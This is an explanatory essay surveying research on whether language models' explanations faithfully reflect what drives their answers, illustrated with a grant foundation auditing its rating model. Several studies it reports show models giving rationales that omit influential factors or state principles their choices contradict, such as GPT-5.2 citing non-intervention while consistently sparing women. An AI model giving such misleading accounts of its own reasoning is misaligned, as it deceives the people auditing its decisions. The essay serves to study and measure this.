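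In one of the medical questions, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but its explanations never mentioned it. They mentioned her vital signs every time and her refusal of further treatment 96% of the time, though these had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

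### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In their test, one model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar question. It does this once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.

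The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the improvement that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. This is a net figure, so in 100 cases the explanations might have corrected eight wrong guesses and made no right ones wrong, or corrected 14 and made six right ones wrong.

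The test covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions called for a yes-or-no prediction from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The two profiles in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the five predictors' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations addressed to users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human readers, though how much depended on how the experimenters constructed the second question and on who was predicting.

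An explanation might help only by showing the predictor which facts usually matter in heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that came from another family and had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
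| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, which supports the claim that self-explanations carry some self-knowledge. But another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what the explanations conveyed was available to any capable model that knew the question and the answer. The rest need not come from introspection. A model that has learned to treat cholesterol as important will give answers that depend on cholesterol and also tend to write about it, even if it has no access to how it produced a particular answer.

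Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average doesn't show. Mayne and colleagues report how often this happened for ten of the models. The rates ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

One such failure came from a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. It let the men die both times, which fits a preference for sparing women but not the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Across all models, NSG was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on the diabetes questions,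 at 42.8%. In the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when the protected characteristics of sex, race or age did.

The same rationales can produce both gains like these and the near-zero acknowledgement of planted cues, because an explanation can describe a model's main criteria and omit others that matter. Suppose an observer of the foundation's model predicts 70 of 100 ratings correctly without seeing any rationales. Of the 30 errors, 20 arise because the observer underestimates how much feasibility affects the ratings, and 10 because the institution's name affects them. The rationales often discuss feasibility and never mention the institution. They help the observer correct eight of the feasibility errors, which gives an NSG of 8/30, or 0.27, while the acknowledgement rate for the institution stays at 0%.

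### Is the explanation enough to account for the answer?

An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the answer. Researchers first applied this idea to explanations that highlight words in the input. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts, DeYoung and colleagues kept only the highlighted words and measured how far the model's score for its original answer fell:

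drop = s(x) − s(x_R)

Here s(x) is the score for the full text and s(x_R) is the score for the highlighted words alone. A small drop means that the highlighted words were enough to produce nearly the same score. The method doesn't work for free-text rationales, because "the plan is realistic" is a judgement about a proposal, not a passage in it that could be kept while the rest is deleted.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, adapted the idea to explanations of any form. In their test, SCSuff, the model answers a question, explains its answer, then writes other inputs that would fit the same explanation and answers those too. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should have the same distribution as the original ones. The foundation's model might explain an 8 by saying that the plan is realistic and the method new. It would then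 write other proposals with realistic plans and new methods, and rate them. If their ratings ranged from 5 to 9, the rationale would have left out something that affected the score.

The result depends on which alternatives the test uses. Nguyen and colleagues prove that unless a model gives the same output for every input that fits an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, the explanation that a proposal has a realistic plan might account for a model's ratings of modestly budgeted proposals from famous universities, but not for its ratings of a more varied group. In their experiments, they had the model write the alternatives so that they reflected its expectations about the inputs, which they regard as a favourable setting for the explanations. They still found the explanations generally insufficient, and sufficiency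 was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

This is compatible with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, since an explanation that corrects a third of a predictor's errors leaves two thirds uncorrected. Sufficiency is also a very demanding standard for a one-sentence rationale. A rationale that fails the test may still name a real criterion, but the foundation cannot treat the reasons in its table as a complete list of what influenced the ratings.

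### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A simpler approach is to ask the model to rewrite the text so that it would reach a different verdict, then submit the new version to the same model. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with two to eight billion parameters and concluded that such counterfactuals could be faithful, informative and easy to verify. A larger study, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), covered models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that the edits did not always change the model's answer. The remedy was to generate many candidates with high randomness and keep those that did change it. This gives usable explanations, but the evidence for them comes from testing the edits rather than from the model's prediction of what would change its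 answer.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a trade-off when models edit a text to change their own answer. Unless asked for a minimal edit, they make changes that succeed trivially, much like rewriting a glowing film review as a hostile one, and these reveal little about the point at which the answer changes. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, models typically change too little and their answer stays the same. The models did not try to predict their own response to the edited text unless told to, and telling them to did not significantly improve the results.

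*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models succeeded more often in changing their own answers, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Both model families are now old.

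In one condition tested by Kalyvas and colleagues, the model first identified the main reason for its original answer and then edited the parts of the text related to that reason. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. The researchers infer that asking for a reason first made the explanations look more human without making them more faithful. The size of the edits may partly explain why fewer answers changed, because a smaller edit is less likely to change an answer even if it targets the right words.

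A failed edit also doesn't prove that the model named the wrong factor. Suppose the foundation's model predicts that cutting a budget from $90,000 to $80,000 would raise the rating, but the rating doesn't rise. The budget may still affect the rating, but only below $60,000, in which case the model was wrong only about the threshold.

### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

Rationales often describe the thing being judged, for instance by calling one answer clearer or more detailed than another. The description can be accurate even if that quality did not affect the verdict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perception, which is how a judge compares two responses on an attribute such as clarity, from prioritization, which is how much that attribute affects the judge's overall choice.

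In one study, 21 language models judged 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate requests, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The study left out two judges whose attribute judgments depended heavily on the order of the responses, and compared the other 19 in pairs. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of home-workout plans, the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers on insightfulness all found plan A more insightful.

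To estimate what each judge gave weight to, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

Pr(A wins) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute according to the judge, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The judges did not report these weights. When the researchers split the data in two, each judge's weights agreed closely across the halves, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.609. It was 0.575 when all judges' weights were calculated from the same set of attribute judgments, so differences in perception cannot explain the lower agreement between judges. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

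Two judges could both write that one workout plan is more specific and the other more insightful, yet choose different winners. A coder would give both rationales the same codes, so the mention rates would record what the judges noticed but not what decided their verdicts.

Perception and weight are harder to separate for some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The weights also come from patterns in existing responses rather than from edits. If more detailed responses also tend to be longer, the regression may credit detail with an effect of length. Cao and colleagues use the weights to describe the judges' behaviour and make no claim about the judges' internal computation.

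### Objections to the measurements

All these comparisons rely on an estimate of what influenced the model, and critics have questioned these estimates, partly because the edits can produce unnatural inputs. Mayne and colleagues applied the editing method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records and obtained medically inconsistent patients. A model's reaction to such patients may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that unnatural text can provoke refusals, and that models may respond to hidden patterns in text written by a language model, for example by favoring their own writing. Such patterns could have affected GPT-4o in the experiments of Matton and colleagues, where it answered questions that it had edited itself.

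Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial patients by pairing similar existing records. This works for tables with a limited number of features, but the foundation is unlikely to find two real proposals that differ only in their budgets. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead made small edits to prompts that people had sent to chat assistants. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. The edited program was as natural as the original, and the misleading names were a plausible cause of the error.

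Correlated concepts are a harder problem. Matton and colleagues assume that one can change a concept without affecting any other, and they acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are related. In the cheerleader's case, her refusal of treatment had a small measured effect, but the description also says that she refuses meals, is anorexic and insists that she is not underweight. A model could still recognise an eating disorder from these details if the refusal of treatment were removed. The refusal may therefore have been part of the real basis for the answer, and citing it may not have been false. To find out, experimenters would have to remove all the related signs together and compare the result with the effect of removing each one alone. Pairs of records that differ in two features allow for combined effects, but they don't show which feature was responsible.

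Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) raise the more general objection that a change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit, because answers and explanations vary between runs. This is a serious problem for experiments that run each version once. If a model picks answer A in 80% of runs and answer B in the rest, with or without the edit, one run of each version will give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

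Repeated runs largely solve the problem of answers varying by chance. Matton and colleagues compared distributions from 50 answers per version. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses per version. They labelled an edit influential only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and not influential only if the change was 15 points or less. They also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a protagonist's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. These strict thresholds make the labels reliable, but they exclude the moderate influences that are likely to be common in ratings.

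Mayne and colleagues used one answer per question in their main test, but they also estimated how much randomness in the models' answers had lowered the scores. For two models, they generated many answers to each question and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one. This predictor would still be wrong whenever a model departed from its usual answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose measured score was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose measured score was 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. This is a good reason to repeat every measurement, but it doesn't show that faithfulness tests are impossible.

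Models can be sensitive to trivial changes such as a removed comma, and repeating the runs does not correct for this because such a change may alter the answer every time. An edit that changes a budget also changes the wording around it, so the model may be reacting to the wording. The foundation could control for this by rewording each proposal without changing its content and measuring how far the ratings move. Only shifts clearly larger than those caused by rewording would count as the influence of a criterion.

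Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests based on a model's outputs check whether those outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. They are right, and this limits what anyone can conclude from such tests about how a network computes its answers. It matters less for the foundation's table, because an edit can show what affects the rating without anyone looking inside the model.

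## Whether people and models can report the weights they used

The grant foundation could also ask its model how much weight it gave to feasibility, novelty and the budget. A criterion's weight is how much the rating changes when that criterion changes and the others stay the same. A stated weight is easier to check than a sentence of praise, because the foundation can compare it with the weight estimated from the ratings. Psychologists have made similar comparisons with people, but disagree about how much people know about their own judgements.

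### Reasons an outsider would also give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often explain their own behaviour no better than an outsider could. In one of their experiments, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The judges tested by Tapwal and colleagues similarly gave reasons for preferring one of two summaries with the same content.

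People also cited factors that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

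Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgement by considering what would plausibly lead someone to it, using rules and assumptions shared within their culture, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. If so, a person's report is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, and an outsider with the same assumptions would be correct just as often.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record, mentioned that she had spilled coffee at the interview, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such factors would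 influence their own ratings. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' predictions | Participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants reported very accurately what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues applied a similar standard to models by comparing a model's own explanations with those of another model. The model's own explanations did slightly better.

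The low correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only five factors, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with quite accurate reports as well as useless ones. The experimenters also never measured any one participant's weights. They estimated the average effect of the spilled coffee by comparing readers who knew about it with readers who didn't. If the accident made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, the average effect could have been zero even if both women reported their own reactions correctly.

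*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) further objected that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new experiments did not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues participants use to work out what answer an experimenter expects. It also called the comparison with observers confounded. The intelligence ratings illustrate this problem, because if a factor works just as everyone expects, people with perfect insight will give the same answer as people who are guessing.

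Nisbett and Wilson conceded some of this. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions of what would have an effect were no better than the participants' reports. They also allowed that the people who denied a position effect may have wanted to avoid looking silly. They claimed that any access people have to their own reasoning is not enough to make their reports generally accurate. They added that such reports may be of little use except for studying explanations themselves, which is close to how Cai and colleagues treat their counts of subjects in models' explanations.

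### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can reliably report information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. People who think aloud while solving a puzzle report this information as it comes up, but those who answer questions later have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less complete, or infer it. People are especially likely to have to infer their reasons, because in many activities they never attend to them.

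Their evidence came largely from experiments in which people sorted cards or learned rules. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) had participants state a rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the stated rule in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Schwartz (1966) asked for the reasons behind placements and found reasons inconsistent with the placement in only two of 1,962 trials. The first result is more persuasive, because a person asked afterwards can make up a reason that fits the placement. The tasks were also unusually favourable to accurate reports, because participants looking for a rule have to keep a candidate rule in mind, which a shopper choosing a pair of stockings does not need to do.

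Ericsson and Simon argued that most of the experiments in the earlier review asked for information that had never been in memory. To say how the crib description changed the impact of the extract, for example, a student would have to know how moving the extract would have been without it, and nobody makes that comparison while reading. Other questions came too late or contained so much background that participants could answer by reasoning from the question alone. On this view, the inaccurate reports are better evidence of problems with the questions than of whether people can report their thoughts.

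Both sides would probably distrust a rationale that a model writes after its rating, because it answers a question about reasons after the judgement has been made. A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud. Young found that traces mentioned planted hints far more often than final answers did, which fits this comparison, although the prompt may have caused much of the difference. The comparison is loose, because Ericsson and Simon based their predictions on the limits of human short-term memory, whereas a model can still use its earlier text when it explains a rating. Their theory also does not imply that a trace contains everything that influenced the answer.

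They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who called a protocol, the record of someone thinking aloud, "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Duncker was writing about people who report their thoughts as they have them. The students who credited the crib description show that people questioned later can cite things that had no effect. Duncker's remark therefore doesn't establish that the 62% for feasibility in the foundation's table is more trustworthy than the 0% for the applicant's institution.

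Professional graders' explanations raise the same problem. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, analysed 400 records in which ten expert tutors had graded narrative essays, assigned levels on a rubric and cited passages as evidence. They removed parts of each record and reconstructed the score from the rest. Removing the rubric information changed the reconstructed scores substantially, while removing the cited passages hardly changed them. Talsania and colleagues suggest that the passages may mainly justify the grades after the fact. But the result has a simpler explanation. If a weak passage led a tutor to assign a low level for structure, the passage affected the score yet adds nothing to a reconstruction that already includes that level.

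### Estimating a judge's weights

To check what a person says about their weights, a researcher needs that person's own weights, not a group average. A standard way to estimate them is to collect many of the person's judgements and fit a regression, which finds the weights that best predict those judgements from the properties of the things judged.

Suppose a human reviewer rates a large set of grant proposals. Half have a realistic work plan (F = 1) and half don't (F = 0), and within each half, equal numbers have a new method (N = 1) and a familiar one (N = 0). These are the reviewer's invented average ratings:

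| Work plan | Method | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic | Familiar | 3 |
| Unrealistic | New | 5 |
| Realistic | Familiar | 7 |
| Realistic | New | 8 |

Because all four combinations are equally common, the weight of each criterion is simply a difference between two averages. Proposals with realistic plans average 7.5 and the others 4, so feasibility has a weight of 3.5. Proposals with new methods average 6.5 and the others 5, so novelty has a weight of 1.5. The fitted equation is

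rating ≈ 3.25 + 3.5F + 1.5N

Feasibility accounts for 3.5 of the five points that the two criteria can add, or 70%. If the reviewer claims to give both criteria equal weight, the claim doesn't match the ratings. The equation's predictions miss each average by a quarter of a point because it gives novelty a single weight, while a new method adds two points to an unrealistic proposal but only one to a realistic proposal.

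The estimated weights also depend on the proposals. If all of them had realistic plans, the regression could not show an influence of feasibility, however much the reviewer cared about it. A reviewer who calls feasibility the most important criterion may be thinking of all the proposals they have ever read, while the regression covers only this set. The effects of criteria that tend to go together, such as realistic plans and famous universities, are also hard to separate. So a mismatch between stated and estimated weights is not always the reviewer's mistake.

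Cao and colleagues estimated their judges' weights in a similar way but had no stated weights to compare them with. Studies of people have made that comparison, and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that some found people's reports of their weights accurate and others found them less so. The highest correlation they cite between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. This is much better than most results in the job-applicant experiment. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, though, it is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that an outsider could not have guessed the same weights.

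### Models trained on random weights

Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment in which guessing would not work. They generated 100 imaginary decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, a computer drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

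score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each x is the value of one attribute, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable, and each w is that attribute's weight. In a simplified example with two attributes, Macbeth might give natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat with values of 0.5 for light and 0.9 for height scores 40 − 36 = 4. A darker flat with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth chooses it for its lower ceilings.

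The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights. The researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was now using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider further choices and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating a decision. They averaged ten such reports per decision-maker. The models couldn't see their earlier choices in these conversations, so they couldn't infer their weights from them.

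The table shows the correlations. "Ordinary weights" are those the models used for 100 new decision-makers that had not appeared in any training.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights with weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use with reports of the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use with reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in use with reports after further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
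| Ordinary weights with reports before training on reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary weights with reports after training on reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Because the weights were random, a model could not guess them from common sense. Most people prefer high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones, so a model that described typical buyers would be wrong about as often as it was right. The training did not instil the random weights perfectly, though, and the models may have kept some of their original, more conventional preferences, which common sense could guess. To test for this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the versions of the models from before the training. These versions' answers were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used, so conventional preferences explain very little of the 0.54 and 0.50.

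A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights, since 50 choices are not many from which to estimate five weights. But a correlation also misses some kinds of error. A model that reported every weight at half its true size would score a perfect 1. The figures also pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice, so the reports could be good for flats and poor for refrigerators.

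For the further training, the researchers showed the models correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They used the original random weights as the correct answers because, if they had used the weights the models had actually learned, the models might have learned to report only where they deviated from the random weights in the direction of common sense. The correlations rose to about 0.75, not far below the best human result.

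The improvement on ordinary weights is the most relevant result for the foundation, whose model has not had random preferences trained into it. It is also the result that guessing could most easily explain. When a model decides which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, common sense about the character may produce both the choice and the reported weights. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model could have guessed these weights equally well. The training may have improved the models' knowledge of their own weights, or it may have taught them to express a sensible guess on the scale from −100 to +100.

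A model that reports its weights well when asked may still leave them out of a rationale. Plunkett and colleagues point out that they tested what models can report, while most research on reasoning traces tests what models mention without being asked. Their prompt named all five attributes and asked for a number for each. A model writing a one-sentence rationale may never mention an attribute that nobody asked about, such as the university on the first page.

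### Does an accurate report require introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models found their weights by introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions for evidence of introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent its own processing and base the report on that representation.

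A model could meet the first condition but not the second. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The message would depend on the internal state and could be reliable, but the rule would be no more introspective than a thermostat. Likewise, a model may produce a true sentence about itself because some internal value makes that sentence likely, without representing the value as a fact about its own processing.

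To test for privileged access, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The researchers gave each description one of two labels based on the model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes while processing text. The model then saw a series of labelled descriptions and had to predict the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took its success as evidence that it could monitor its internal states. But the labels largely followed whether an action was unethical, which the model could tell from the description. When Singh and colleagues derived labels that no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

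In another version of the task, the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the hidden states. A simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on word representations from before the network had processed the words in context predicted these labels at least as well as the model did, without access to the later hidden states. They found the same with labels for how strongly a model held to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. With three possible labels, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, and classifiers that saw only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time. These classifiers play the same role as the observers in the job-applicant experiment. A model's success is not evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider with less information does equally well.

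A third experiment meets the first condition by design. Lindsey (2025) altered the internal activations of Claude models to add a concept and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Sometimes they did, although nothing in the text revealed the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for instance by insisting that the model was obsessed with it. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40.2% of the internal alterations but attributed another 37.6% to the prompt. It may have detected that something was unusual without detecting what had happened. An auditor would face a similar problem if a model could tell that something odd had affected a rating but couldn't say what.

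Singh and colleagues call the random-weights study the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. They accept that it deals well with privileged access, but note that an observer who can collect many of the model's choices can also estimate the weights, as the experimenters did. They consider the second condition unresolved because training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored something like the fact "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" in the model. The model could then retrieve this fact when asked, as a person might remember being left-handed, without observing how it makes any particular choice.

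For someone who only needs accurate reports, a true statement about the weights is equally useful whether the model monitored its own processing (second-order computation) or retrieved a stored fact. But a stored fact would describe only a general tendency, and a single rating can depart from it. The foundation's model might correctly report that it usually gives the budget little weight, even though an enormous budget has just lowered one proposal's rating by six points.

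Privileged access matters more, because it affects when the reports will be wrong. A model that bases its reported weights on common sense will be accurate as long as its criteria are conventional, but wrong when a proposal's length or a famous university raises its ratings, which is the kind of case an audit is supposed to find. Average accuracy on ordinary criteria is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would report an unexpected one. The foundation can test this by choosing some criteria that nobody would expect to matter and comparing the model's reported weights with the results of edits or a regression.

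### General principles and particular choices

A question about weights can also be too general. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models which principles they favoured, then gave them specific choices that tested those principles. They borrowed economists' distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. Their 23 general questions covered topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas. One was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the related scenarios, the model controlled a car that could save five pedestrians by swerving, which would kill one or two other people.

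They worded each general question in ten ways and recorded how often the model endorsed a principle. They then recorded how often its choices in the specific scenarios followed that principle, and took the difference:

deviation = |share of choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers but followed it in only 53% of its choices would have a deviation of 0.37. Deviations varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, a complete reversal, on one question about risk, and Gemini had a deviation of 0 on one about fairness.

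A model's choice in a scenario can deviate from its answer to a general question without making that answer a false report. Gu and colleagues asked models whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, then had them choose a partner while playing a named character. The first answer is a belief about people, so the choice can differ from it without inconsistency. They also asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but the scenarios gave no neutral alternative to "he" or "she" for a nurse or an engineer. And a model that would sacrifice one person to save five might reasonably refuse to sacrifice two. Gu and colleagues changed such details on purpose to see when choices would shift, so their averages partly reflect how much the scenarios differed from the general questions.

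The mismatch is still a problem when people ask a model about its criteria in the abstract. If the foundation's model answers that novelty matters most in research funding, that answer may reflect a common opinion rather than the weights the model uses. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by asking for weights while the model was considering two particular options. Similarly, the foundation could show the model proposals from the current round and ask for a numerical weight for each criterion the foundation wants to check. It could then compare these weights with those estimated from the model's ratings of the same proposals.

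## How asking for a reason changes the rating

A request for a reason is one more instruction in the prompt, and the model produces its rating under that instruction. Suppose the grant foundation rated its proposals in spring by asking for a number alone. In autumn, rejected applicants want to know why they scored badly, so the foundation runs the proposals again and asks for a sentence of explanation before the number. If x is the spring prompt and x′ is the same prompt with the request added, the two procedures are:

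Spring: y ∼ p(y | x)

Autumn: z ∼ p(z | x′), then y′ ∼ p(y′ | x′, z)

The explanation z may have helped produce the autumn rating y′, but it played no part in the spring rating y, which decided who got the money. If a proposal scored 4 in spring and 7 in autumn, the foundation would be defending a rejection with the reasons for a much better score. Even if both scores were 4, the model could have reached them in different ways.

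### One housing survey in three formats

Cai and colleagues measured how much the answer format matters in their study of attitudes to affordable housing. The questionnaire described a project either an eighth of a mile or two miles from the respondent's home, and three open-weight models answered it playing various American residents. There were 90 prompt sets, five for each combination of three parties, three housing situations and two question orders. Each model answered every set in three formats, with everything else unchanged: the choice only, the choice and then a brief explanation (rating-first), and a brief explanation and then the choice (rationale-first).

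The comparison used four answers per set, all on four-point scales: support for the project and a referendum vote at each distance. For each model and explanation format, this gives 360 comparisons with the choice-only answers.

| Model | Rating-first: same answer as choice only | Rationale-first: same answer as choice only | Excess disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 |
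| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that rationale-first answers differed from choice-only answers in 20.6% to 35.3% of cases. Some of these answers would have differed anyway, because the models' output was partly random and the prompts were worded differently. The rating-first runs give a rough idea of how many, since an explanation written after a choice can't have affected it, and any disagreement in these runs must have another source. Subtracting this disagreement leaves the excess in the last column, which for Gemma is 98.6 − 64.7 = 33.9 points.

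The baseline is rough, partly because Cai and colleagues did not run the choice-only format twice and so could not separate chance from the effect of the wording. The models also answered several questions in a session, so an explanation of one choice may still have been in the context when the model made the next. If so, the baseline is too high and the excess is too low. The excess is also not the exact share of choices that the explanations changed, because chance and an explanation can push the same answer in opposite directions.

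Phi-4's rating-first answers differed from its choice-only answers in 20.6% of cases, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the study's main runs, the researchers grouped answers on support for housing by party, housing situation and question, and Phi-4 gave the same answer every time in at least half of these groups. The request for a reason probably changed many of its choices before it wrote any explanation.

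The models also differed in the direction of their changes. All of Gemma's answers that changed in the rationale-first format became less supportive of the housing project, which is hard to attribute to chance. For Qwen, 18.3% of answers became less supportive and 2.2% became more supportive. Phi-4's changes nearly cancelled out, with 15.3% of answers less supportive and 14.4% more supportive, so its average score moved by only 0.011 points. Comparing only the averages would suggest that the format made no difference to Phi-4, although almost 30% of its answers changed.

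### The same codebook, different counts

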